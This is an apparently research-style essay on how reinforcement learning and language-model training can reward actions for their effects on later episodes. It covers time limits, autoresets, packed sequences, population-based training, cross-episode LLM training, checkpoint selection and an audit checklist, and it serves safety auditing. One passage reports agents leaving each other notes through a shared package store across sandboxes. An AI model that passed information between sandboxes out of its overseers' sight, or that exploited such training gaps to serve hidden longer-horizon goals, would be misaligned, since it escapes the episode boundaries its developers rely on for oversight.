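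Credit can cross the end of an episode if the environment keeps running. NetworkGym's *Handling Time Limits* describes a simulator that divides its record into episodes of a fixed number of steps but continues from where it was, so the last state of one episode leads straight into the next. Here V(s′) predicts reward that the agent will actually collect in a later episode, and bootstrapping credits earlier actions with it. The same would happen in the two-choice game if a programmer labelled midnight a time limit. With a critic whose input includes the start, the average update would be pq(1 − 10γ), even with no bug in the code.

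The choice comes down to one variable. Gymnasium is a widely used library that connects training algorithms to environments, and it reports separately whether an episode *terminated* (the task ended) or was *truncated* (something outside the task cut it off). Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* marks this target as incorrect, where "done" covers both cases:

reward + γ × (1 − done) × next value

It recommends replacing "done" with "terminated", which is good advice for estimating values accurately. But in an environment that persists across truncations, only the "done" version, which is marked incorrect, keeps credit inside the episode.

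Older code often made that "mistake". Before version 0.26, Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, mainly signaled the end of an episode with a single "done", and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that many implementations treated every ending alike. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" handled the difference correctly. The library's developers split the signal to correct this, so code that handles the difference correctly now bootstraps at boundaries where code that treats every ending alike would stop.

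Published descriptions often omit which version the researchers used. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, especially those in which agents often reached the limit, but noted that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Readers therefore can't tell the training horizon from a description like "PPO with 1,000-step episodes". *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot learning, gives enough detail to determine it. Its advantage formula contains an explicit term that switches bootstrapping off at true endings, and the researchers state that they mask prediction targets that would cross from one episode into another.

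### Automatic resets

To collect data quickly, programs run many copies of an environment in parallel and reset each copy when its episode ends. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, explains that Gymnasium can reset the copies automatically in two ways, and each makes a different mistake easy to make at the boundary between episodes.

In same-step mode, the library resets the environment within the step that ends the episode. It records the first observation of the new episode as the "next observation" and stores the real final observation elsewhere. Code that bootstraps from the next observation at a time limit therefore uses the value of the new episode's start. In the two-choice game, this again gives pq(1 − 10γ) if the start shows whether there was a gift. Clean resets would remove the incentive to help the next episode, but the error would still distort behaviour within an episode, because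 an agent would get the predicted value of a fresh start added to its credit for reaching the time limit but not for finishing the task.

In next-step mode, the library returns the real final observation and resets on the following step, ignoring the action the agent chooses for that step. This leaves a false row in the record that runs from the last observation of one episode to the first observation of the next. Towers warns programmers to leave such rows out of stored data or mask their errors.

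An unmasked row does little direct harm to the policy. The agent's action had no effect, so its score averages to zero against whatever follows. The damage comes through the critic, which learns from the false row that the final observation is worth γ times the value of the next start. Suppose the code treats each day of the game as cut off by a time limit, and the final observation shows what the agent did. Bootstrapping from that observation then gives an average update of

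pq(1 − 10γ²)

At γ = 0.99 this is nearly as strong a push toward cooperation as forgetting the flag altogether, although the flag is correct everywhere.

*The Value of Autoresetting*, a guide to the two modes, warns that advantages from a new episode must not "bleed back" into the old one. However, its sample code masks the first row of each batch in the opposite way to every other row, keeping it if an episode has just ended and dropping it if not. Unless the caller inverts the input for that row beforehand, the program will train on false first rows and discard valid ones.

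Code written for one mode can't run in the other without changes. According to Gymnasium's *Vector* page, an older version replaced an episode's final observation with the first observation after the reset, while Towers gives next-step as the default in version 1.1. Upgrading can therefore change what "next observation" means at every episode boundary, even if the learning algorithm stays the same.

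### Rewards for a set of attempts

Some algorithms carry credit between attempts by design. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions about very large photos by zooming in. Its method, CrossRPO, uses sets of up to three versions of a photo that differ only in one small object. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone in the first version, a calculator in the second and a TV remote in the third. An agent that always guesses "smartphone" is right about only one version, so an agent has to look at the object to solve the whole set.

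If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of answering each version correctly, CrossRPO maximises

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + κ × p₁p₂p₃

where κ is the weight on solving the whole set. The advantage of one attempt is

(1 + κw) × (its own score − the average score of the other attempts at the same version)

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and w is the product of the success rates on the other two versions. A right answer about the remote can therefore count up to 1 + κ times as much if the agent also recognises the phone and the calculator.

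This credit changed what the agents learned. At the highest resolution, agents trained with CrossRPO solved 63.3% of sets, compared with 58.7% for the same method without the extra weight and 59.3% for GRPO. The gain over separate training disappeared when w came from photos belonging to other questions.

The reward depends on several attempts, but it gives the agent no incentive to use one attempt to help another, because Lin and colleagues sample all attempts independently. The agent sees one version at a time and can't affect its success on another. Their proof that the update is unbiased relies on this independence.

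If the attempts shared a folder, that would no longer hold. All versions have the object in the same place, so an attempt that found it could leave a note saying where to zoom. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and its note raises w by Δ if the attempt was right and is useless if it was wrong. The average advantage of leaving a note is then

κΔ × s(1 − s)

With κ = 1, s = ½ and Δ = 0.2, this is 0.05, so training would slowly teach the agent to leave notes. A note that helped equally whether or not its writer succeeded would not be reinforced on average, because the larger weight would magnify the writer's failures as much as its successes.

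Other methods share credit less selectively. *ODYSSE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant on separately sampled steps and adds to every step's advantage a score computed from the whole interaction.

### Gradients between token positions

In the cases so far, credit crosses the episode boundary as a number that multiplies an action's score. It can also cross through backpropagation, which traces a loss back through every calculation that contributed to it.

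A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each position in a text. Later positions read the earlier hidden states through a mechanism called attention. In ordinary training, the loss at each position measures how badly the model predicted the next token there, which suggests that each prediction is a separate episode. But the loss at position 20 also depends on hidden states from positions 1 to 19, so backpropagation adjusts the computation at those positions too. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and ∇ᵢ is the gradient through the computation at position i, the full gradient is

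Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The terms with j greater than i train the model to compute things now that will help it later, so calling one token an "episode" would be misleading, as Carlsmith warned.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed these terms and measured how much worse the model performed. In their "myopic" training, later positions read a detached copy of the earlier hidden states. The program treats the copied values as constants, so no gradient flows back into the computation that produced them. If myopic models do much worse, ordinary models must be computing information specifically for later use, which the paper calls pre-caching. If they do about as well, the features that help with the present token, which the paper calls breadcrumbs, happen to help with later ones too.

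In their artificial task, a small transformer had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs at randomly chosen positions. It could do this well only by computing each sine in advance. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model still computed the sines in advance when only 1% of positions required the sum, although about 90% of the sines then went unused.

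On natural text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could see only the current token reached 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, but found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so part of their loss may come from adapting to the cut. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes informal experiments that showed the same trend in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

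Later work suggests that predicting the next token and storing information for later positions compete for the same computation. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, gave transformers a separate stream of computation for each role. At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.068. A control with the same extra computation but no separation lowered it by 0.048, so separating the roles accounts for roughly 0.02 of the reduction. How far ahead models prepare depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states held information mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but about much more distant ones in a path-finding task.

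Cutting the gradients doesn't remove every feature that is useful only later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If a feature helps with the immediate prediction at position 20, training will strengthen it there, and the model may then compute it at position 5 as well. In a model trained on the board game Othello, they found that both pre-caching and shared parameters led the model to represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move, and they estimated that the shared parameters contributed more. In one of their artificial tasks, however, models trained without pre-caching gradients could not learn the solution, because it required one layer to prepare information that only a later layer could use.

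The gradient can be cut at different points. Wu and colleagues detach the hidden states but let the later loss train the parameters that convert those states into inputs for attention. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after that conversion, which also stops the later loss from training those parameters. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), which trains a language model to make several passes over the same text, shows how a cut can be incomplete. By default, its program blocks gradients from a later pass to an earlier one, which would otherwise train the first pass to produce output that helps the second. But the block covers only the predicted probabilities, so the table that turns tokens into numbers still receives some gradient through the output that one pass gives the next.

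This channel trains the model's computation but doesn't by itself reward its choice of words. In pretraining the text is fixed, so a model can't lower its loss by steering toward text that is easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness, and notes that it partly fails when the training text comes from language models. A gradient can cross between episodes of reinforcement learning only if the model uses numbers in the later episode that it computed during the earlier one. That can happen if a memory made of hidden states carries over, or if the training program puts both episodes into one sequence.

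### Packed sequences

Programs often pack several short texts into one long sequence because hardware handles full-length sequences more efficiently. Monea and colleagues do this in pretraining, but they mask attention so that no position can attend to a different document. They also leave the marker between documents out of the loss so that the model never learns to predict the start of an unrelated text.

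If the mask fails, each document's loss also trains the hidden states of the documents before it. In reinforcement learning, the loss on Tuesday's episode would train the model to compute things during Monday's episode that help with Tuesday's. The recorded actions are constants, so this gradient gives Monday's actions no direct credit for Tuesday's reward. But Monday's hidden states determine the probabilities of those actions, so the gradient could change the probabilities as a side effect.

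A leaking mask also creates a mismatch between acting and training, as reused data does. Suppose the agent chose Tuesday's action without seeing Monday's, defecting with probability 0.5. During training, the mask leaks the fact that the agent cooperated on Monday, and the training program recomputes that probability as 0.6. With no baseline or importance weights, the 10-point gift then adds 10 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −1 to the average update, which pushes the agent toward cooperating. A mask that fails only during training can therefore bring the gift back into the update even if every reward, discount and end-of-episode flag is correct.

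## Which training methods have learned to serve later episodes?

Most of the failures described so far were calculated from update rules. Researchers have also trained agents that could help later episodes by giving up reward in the present one, and some of those agents learned to do it. Krueger and colleagues ran the first of these experiments. In 2026, other groups deliberately trained language models to serve later episodes.

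### A game against one's past self

The main experiment uses a close relative of the two-choice game. The agent's reward depends on its present choice and on the choice it made one step earlier:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last step | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, and cooperating adds one point to the next step's reward. An agent that cooperates with probability p averages (p − 1)/2 points a step, so constant defection earns −½ and constant cooperation earns 0. The agent sees nothing before it chooses. Its policy is a single number, the log-odds of defecting, which starts at a random value.

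Krueger and colleagues trained this agent with REINFORCE and a discount of zero, so each choice got credit only for the reward on the same step. They counted a learner as failing the test if it cooperated more often than it defected. Plain REINFORCE learners almost never failed. That agrees with the calculation for the two-choice game, which here gives an average update of pq/2 toward defecting.

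They then put the same learners inside population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the game. Every T steps, the program ranks the learners by their reward on the last of those steps. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes each learner's learning rate a little. Between selections, each learner keeps training with REINFORCE and a discount of zero.

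The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. Large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate, although neither the rewards nor the learners' own update rule had changed. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy, and short intervals let selection act more often. Long intervals also give REINFORCE more time to push every learner toward defecting. They have little benefit in this game, because a gift lasts only one step and the ranking depends only on the final step.

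### Why selection at every step can favour cooperation

One explanation is that selection is based on a learner's performance over a longer span than REINFORCE updates are. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusted the agent's parameters to raise its total reward over the last T steps. Agents trained this way cooperated in some runs, but only when T was greater than 1.

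Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when selection was based on a single step, because a learner's present policy is correlated with the state it inherited. A learner that tends to cooperate today probably cooperated yesterday, so it probably starts today with the benefit of that cooperation. In the two-choice game, a learner that cooperates with probability p, and whose policy has not changed since yesterday, has an expected reward of 1 + 9p points today. Ranking learners by one day's reward therefore tends to place the cooperative ones higher, even though cooperating today only lowers today's reward.

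The ranking picks out cooperative learners better when each learner is more consistent. The highest reward goes to a learner that cooperated yesterday and defected today. A learner that cooperates with probability p and defects with probability q shows that pair with probability pq, which is the same whether it cooperates 70% of the time or defects 70% of the time. With policies spread as they were at the start of these experiments, about 21% of learners would show that pair on a given step, enough to fill the whole top fifth. The opposite pair would fill the bottom fifth, so selection would depend very little on p. Once most learners nearly always repeat their own previous choice, such switches become rare, and the top fifth fills with steady cooperators and the bottom fifth with steady defectors.

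Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always do the same thing unless selection changes them. All five are cooperating when one, A1, switches to defecting. Selection replaces one learner after each step:

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies A1 onto A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies A2 onto A1 |
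| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A2 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Nothing left to change |

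Under the rules they give, the cycle does not repeat, although they write that it does and end their account after the second step. A2's first defection earns ½ only because A2 had cooperated just before, and by the third step both defectors are getting the results of their own defections. Defection reaches two of the five learners and then dies out. The example shows how a cooperative population can resist defection when selection is based on only one step at a time, but it leaves out the REINFORCE updates, which would keep producing new defectors.

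### Prediction and recommendation

The same thing can happen in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict given targets and there is no reward. In a second test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner guess two random numbers at each step. Both numbers are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for the present step. But if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the present step and removes the first number's variance from the error on the next, so it lowers the total error if that variance is above 0.25. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not sacrifice present accuracy in this way, but learners in large populations often did.

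Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulates their news recommender, using a small neural network, ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more loyal to the site when they like the top article, and each article they see in that position increases their interest in its topic. Both effects make the audience easier to predict over time. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection every ten steps. With selection, the predictions became accurate sooner, the user base and the users' interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

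The researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy, because greater accuracy alone might make a recommender change its audience more. Learners under selection had shifted their audiences more than ordinary learners had when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low. The simulation has audience drift built in, and the audience typically collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps anyway, so it is weaker evidence than the cooperation game, where a learner has to give up reward to produce the effect.

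### Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward follows each action. When the discount is zero and the agent observes nothing, each Q-value is a running average of the reward for that action, the same estimate that failed the drift test earlier. The agent picks an action at random on 10% of steps and otherwise takes the one with the higher average.

In 10 of 30 runs, Krueger and colleagues saw this agent cooperate most of the time, typically on 80–90% of steps. They had given it one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −½, and had fixed the first state as cooperative. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. In some runs the agent was still cooperating after 50,000 steps, though they had not proved that it would do so forever.

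The Q-values show how the averages misled the agent. In the cooperating runs, the Q-values for cooperating and defecting were both around −0.07. Cooperating earns 0 after a cooperative step and −1 otherwise, so an average of −0.07 means that 93% of cooperative choices followed another one. Defecting earns ½ after a cooperative step and −½ otherwise, so the same average means that only 43% of defections followed cooperation. An agent with those two percentages cooperates on 86% of steps, which matches what the researchers observed. Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting after the same previous action, but it followed cooperation 50 percentage points more often, which raised its average reward by exactly enough to make up the difference.

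The balance maintains itself. While cooperating has the higher average reward, the agent's occasional random defections nearly always follow cooperation and earn ½, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row. Each defection after the first earns −½, and this soon lowers the average for defecting because that average is based on few observations. The agent then returns to cooperating.

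If the agent has already defected many times, its average for defecting falls more slowly, while random attempts at cooperation earn −1 and make cooperating look worse. The agent can then get stuck defecting, as it did in the other 20 runs, where the Q-values were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. The planted memory and cooperative start make this less likely because they give defecting a low average before the agent has any experience.

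### The link to decision theory

Carlsmith compared the simple policy-gradient update with causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what an act causes. Under evidential decision theory, an agent prefers the act after which it should expect the best outcome, whether or not the act causes that outcome. The Q-learner's averages work in a similar way, because cooperating goes with high reward only as a sign that the agent also cooperated the day before.

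*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner follows evidential decision theory if it repeats actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows why many algorithms don't cooperate even though they learn from past rewards.

They study environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is cautious may cut in front of it more often. Their simplest case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. In their version, taking one box pays 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of taking one box, and taking both always adds 5. The two-choice game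 has the same structure in the long run, because cooperating pays 10p on average and defecting pays 10p + 1, where p is now the agent's probability of cooperating.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available to an agent with that policy. They prove that a learner which estimates the value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy, if its estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, even though an agent that always takes only one box earns more. By the same reasoning, the only ratifiable policy in the two-choice game is to defect.

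The cooperating Q-learners don't contradict this theorem. They never stop exploring, and they never converge, because their highest-valued action keeps changing. Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often a learner takes each action in the long run, and these allow an agent to take one box almost all the time while its policy never settles. An agent that stops exploring can settle on one box, because it no longer tries taking both and so doesn't learn that this would earn more reward. An audit of a value-based learner therefore needs to check its exploration schedule as well as its discount.

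Bell and colleagues point out that the earlier results leading to evidential decision theory mostly concern learners that value whole policies. Their own learners choose a policy but value single actions. This difference explains much of the pattern in the experiments. Population-based training ranks whole policies, and a policy that stayed in place overnight also determined the start it inherited. REINFORCE compares the actions one policy could take after a start that none of them can change. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, so the comparison with REINFORCE is based on the calculations for the two-choice game.

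### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. N learners share N copies of the environment, and each learner moves to a different copy after every step. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner uses the same copy twice before the next selection.

In the two-choice game, a learner that cooperates with probability p would then receive its gifts from the learner that used the copy before it. If the previous learner cooperates with probability p′, the current one expects 10p′ + 1 − p points. Cooperating now loses a learner a point and helps a competitor, so selection favours defecting. Swapping also breaks the link between a Q-learner's past choices and how its current episode starts, so its averages again favour defecting by half a point.

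Swapping reduced cooperation in both population tests to nearly the level of plain learners, and no Q-learner came to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval (10 learners, T = 1), where agents still cooperated on as many as 20% of steps. One possible reason is that selection fills a small population with near-copies, so when a learner cooperates, the benefit often goes to another learner much like itself.

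Swapping works because the learners differ, which limits the method. If all N copies of the environment contain the same model, as in most language-model training, each episode still starts from conditions left by an agent with the same habits. Moving the model between copies would stop a single recorded trajectory from benefiting from its own earlier actions, but a running average of reward for each action could still favour cooperation.

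Context swapping failed in the recommender. The copies of the simulated audience become different as they respond to different learners, so the best recommendation for one copy may be poor for the next. Swapping slowed learning without selection, but had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience shifted when selection was used. Krueger and colleagues had expected this and ran the test for completeness. The method also requires that copies of the environment can't affect one another. OpenAI's agents left each other notes through a shared package store, which would violate this requirement because a note left by an agent in one sandbox could help an agent in any other.

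### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a policy without computing gradients through it. The program adds random noise to the parameters, runs the altered policy, and records its reward. It repeats this with many samples of noise and moves the parameters toward the versions that scored well. Because reward varies between episodes, an engineer might run each altered policy for m episodes in a row and use the mean reward.

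In the two-choice game, the length of that run decides what the agent learns. Suppose a perturbation changes the probability of cooperating to p′. The first of its m episodes begins with whatever the previous perturbation left behind. The other m − 1 begin with the results of its own choices. Its expected mean reward is therefore

constant + p′ × (10(m − 1)/m − 1)

Raising the log-odds of defecting lowers p′ at a rate of pq, so the average push toward defecting is

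pq × (1 − 10(m − 1)/m)

At m = 1 this is +pq, the same as REINFORCE. At m = 2 it is −4pq, and for large m it approaches −9pq. REINFORCE gives the same values when engineers merge several days into one episode. But here every day is still a separate episode with its own reward, and the engineer may think of m only as a way to reduce noise. In Krueger and colleagues' game, where the gift is worth only twice the gain from defecting, the two incentives would cancel at m = 2 and training would favour cooperation from m = 3.

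The order of the trials matters too. A common refinement tests each perturbation and its mirror image, which changes every parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction, then updates on the difference between their scores. If the two run one after the other in the same environment, for one day each, any reward that the original passes on to the next day counts toward the mirror image's score. The average push toward defecting is then 6pq, six times what the agent's own daily reward justifies. Resetting the environment before each trial removes both distortions.

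### Running the test on language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by a co-author of the original experiments, proposes using the cooperation game on language models. (HI-ADS stands for "hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes.) The post reports no results, but it explains that the experiment is harder than it looks because the game tests a learning algorithm, while a language model has already finished most of its training and someone has to tell it what the goal is.

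A tester could describe the game in a prompt, but the answer might depend on the wording. The post instead recommends fine-tuning the model in the game with reinforcement learning that counts only present reward. If the model still learned to cooperate, the author would take this as fairly strong evidence that it was malign and treat it with extreme caution. One reply objects that the model might only be imitating a character who plans ahead, since its training text contains many such characters. One suggested answer is to test the model on material far from its training data, such as an invented language. A capable model might also recognise the game, because the original paper is probably in its training data.

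Fine-tuning on small batches with PPO, or with an optimiser that acts on the sign of each update, can push even a one-parameter policy toward cooperation. A tester would first have to run the same fine-tuning code on a simple agent and confirm that the agent learns to defect. Otherwise the tester could mistake a fault in the code for a disposition in the model.

### Training language models across episodes on purpose

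Some developers now want models that serve later episodes, because an assistant that works in one place for weeks should learn from its early tasks. Lin and colleagues, whose reward counts successes across three attempts at the same task, trained models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle. They then tested the models on a maze and on the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which had been in training. For comparison, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same games with reward for single attempts. The success rates on the third attempt were:

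| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Trained with single-attempt reward | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with three-attempt reward | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement in the maze and none of it in Mastermind. After failing once in the maze, the model trained on three attempts visited 4.69 new positions on its next try, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single attempts and 1.64 for the original model. Single-attempt reward can therefore teach most of the habit of trying something new after a failure.

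*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended training from repeated attempts at one task to sequences of different tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model writes short hints, which the program adds to the prompt for the next task. In one environment, the model must reach a goal on an icy grid with holes by choosing among four moves. The program scrambles which direction each move goes and keeps the same assignment for the whole sequence. A model that starts next to three holes has a 75% chance of falling in on its first move, unless it has learned the directions from earlier tasks.

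Their update credits each task with the mean of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks in the sequence. The baseline is the average of that mean at the same position across eight runs of the same sequence. Writing the hints earns only a small reward for correct formatting, plus a share of the later tasks' rewards. Training therefore rewards the hint-writing episode almost entirely for its effects on later episodes.

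Over four days of the two-choice game, this rule gives average updates of −2.25pq, −3pq and −4.5pq on the first three days and +pq on the last. The first three grow in size because the algorithm divides by the number of days remaining. An agent that knew which day it was would learn to cooperate until the last day and then defect, so the incentivized episode would end when the sequence does.

In the scrambled grid, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task of a sequence and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The advantage of having done three earlier tasks therefore grew from 10 percentage points to 31. Training only on sequences of four tasks also improved the model's performance on sequences of eight. On simulated science and engineering problems, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with the same approach roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger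 model in the Qwen family.

These gains come from both writing useful hints and using them well, but only the writing serves later episodes. The prompt also includes a statement that what the model learns may help with similar tasks later, so some of the behaviour may come from following instructions. Neither study includes a choice like the one in the two-choice game, where the helpful action reduces present reward by a known amount. Both studies show that current methods can train language models by crediting actions in one task for rewards in later tasks, and that this improves the models' later performance.

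How precisely a method assigns credit affects how long its sequences of episodes can be. Lin and colleagues credit every action with the total reward from all three attempts, so an action in the third attempt gets credit for successes in the first two, which it can't have affected. This adds noise to the training updates without changing their average. Chen and colleagues found that this approach did not work on their scrambled grid, and they argue that it limits the length of the sequences. Their own method leaves out rewards that came before the action, though they expect to need a discount or a limited window for much longer sequences.

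### Selection by developers

Developers also train several versions of a model with different settings, keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) that scores best, and build the next model from what worked. Carlsmith counts this selection as an outer loop that could favour serving later episodes. In his simplest example, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the final game. If agents could do better in the final game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour those that did.

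Carlsmith thinks such loops will often be much weaker than gradient descent. He considers researchers' trial and error weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is. Picking one agent out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter after every batch. Selection is also limited to the models that training has produced. Suppose 100 runs of the two-choice game end with cooperation rates around 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Keeping the run with the highest average reward would typically give an agent that cooperates 7.5% of the time.

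That estimate depends on the runs being alike. A third of the Q-learning runs with the special start ended in cooperation, and those runs earned far more reward than the others. A developer who trained three such agents and kept the best would get a cooperator about 70% of the time, or 98% of the time with ten agents. Policy-gradient runs can also end in different places when the baseline is low or the learning rate is high, and the developer would then be choosing among very different agents.

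Selection is even more powerful when it chooses the update rule. Suppose a developer compares two versions of the training code for the two-choice game, one with a correct end-of-episode flag and one without. The agent ends up earning about 1 point a day under the correct version and about 10 under the faulty one. Keeping the better-scoring version takes a single bit of selection, but from then on gradient descent pushes the agent toward cooperation, at nearly the full −9pq. Carlsmith's comparison treats the outer loop as competing with gradient descent, but here the outer loop determines which way gradient descent pushes. A search over discounts, episode lengths or ways of handling time limits could have the same effect.

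Repeating selection strengthens its effect if each round starts from the winners of the last. Population-based training overcame REINFORCE this way, though its populations and intervals produced far more selection than a developer would by choosing among a few runs. A milder form is already ordinary practice. For each of three subject areas, Chen and colleagues chose the earliest checkpoint that came close to the best performance, then trained a single new model to imitate all three. That training used gradient descent to give the new model whatever habits the checkpoints had.

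In an experiment comparing models of different sizes, Lin and colleagues selected checkpoints by a later episode, reporting the one with the highest success rate on the third attempt. The largest model did better on the third attempt than the smaller ones but could do worse on the first. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their early attempts to gather information. This selection method could also have contributed, because it favours checkpoints that give up early success for later success.

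The measure developers use to select checkpoints therefore matters as much as how strongly they select. In the two-choice game, average reward over a continuous training run is 1 + 9p, where p is how often the model cooperates, so selecting on it favours cooperation. If developers instead test each checkpoint on single days, with starting states drawn from a fixed mix, the model loses a point each time it cooperates and gets no later reward for it, so the checkpoint that defects most often scores highest.

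## How could a real training run be checked?

A developer who wants to show that training ignores later episodes needs a specification detailed enough to work out the average update, and tests showing that the code matches the specification. The name of an algorithm and a few settings are not enough, because the same description fits both code that sets the end-of-episode flag and code that omits it.

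### What to write down

| What to specify | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Which rewards reach which action | The code for returns and advantages, and a replayed batch showing which rewards change an action's credit |
| How the program computes the baseline and any normaliser | Their inputs, the data used to fit them, and a log of each value beside the action it judged |
| What the program averages before any non-linear step | Batch size, gradient steps per batch, the age of the data, and the order of averaging, clipping, capping and rescaling |
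| Where episodes end | The end-of-episode flags, the time-limit rule, the reset mode, and the raw record around a sample of boundaries |
| What persists between episodes | A list of everything an episode can write to, including agent memory and random-number state, and a search for planted markers after resets |
| How the program samples and filters tasks | The sampler's code and log, and the reason for every discarded episode |
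| Every selection step outside the gradient | A record of all runs and checkpoints, including abandoned ones, and the measure used to choose among them |

An error in a single row can reverse what a model learns from the two-choice game, even if every other row is correct. The specification also has to describe one particular run, including its library versions, because a library upgrade can change what happens at every episode boundary.

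Some of this takes only a few sentences to state. In their robot-learning paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that they split the episodes into two groups and score each group with a critic trained on the other. This rules out a baseline that has memorised the rewards it is compared with. They also label the top 30% of action sequences in each task as positive and the rest as negative. An auditor would list this as a non-linear step, because a sequence can lose its positive label when other episodes improve.

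### Auditing a published report

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the training of Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter language model for long office tasks. The report suits an audit because it defines an episode precisely, as one attempt at one task with one outcome. The team used reinforcement learning in two stages, first to train a specialist in long tasks and again after averaging that specialist's parameters with those of a second specialist. The table covers the second stage unless it mentions the first.

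| Item | Stated | Can be inferred | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The main agent's tokens get credit for the outcome of the whole task | No credit from other tasks' outcomes | The code for this run |
| Baseline | A critic that starts as a copy of the policy and gets two updates per policy update | The critic sees only the text before each token | Any rescaling of advantages across a batch; the early stage's group baseline |
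| Averaging | 128 attempts per update; data up to three policy versions old; gradient clipping at 1.0 | Clipping applies to the whole batch | How the program applies its limits on importance weights |
| Episode ends | Shortening the context does not end an episode | No predicted value carries over from the next task | What happens at a time-out |
| Persistence | Execution state is separate for each episode | Files do not normally carry over | Shared caches, accounts and outside services |
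| Tasks | The team keeps tasks on which a stronger model clearly beats a weaker one | Most filtering comes before training | Whether the policy's own results changed the mix during a run |
| Selection | The team compared two ways of merging the specialists on benchmarks | Benchmark scores influenced the choice | How many runs and checkpoints it tried |

The report is clearest about rewards. A long task can take hundreds of calls to the model, and when the context window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Training also assigns these summaries credit for the final outcome. The discount is 1, and λ is 1 − 1/(1.5L), where L is the number of trained tokens. The prediction error at the end of the task reaches the first token with a weight of about e^(−2/3), or 0.51, however long the task is. The incentivized episode is therefore the whole task, and treating one context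 window as an episode would underestimate its length.

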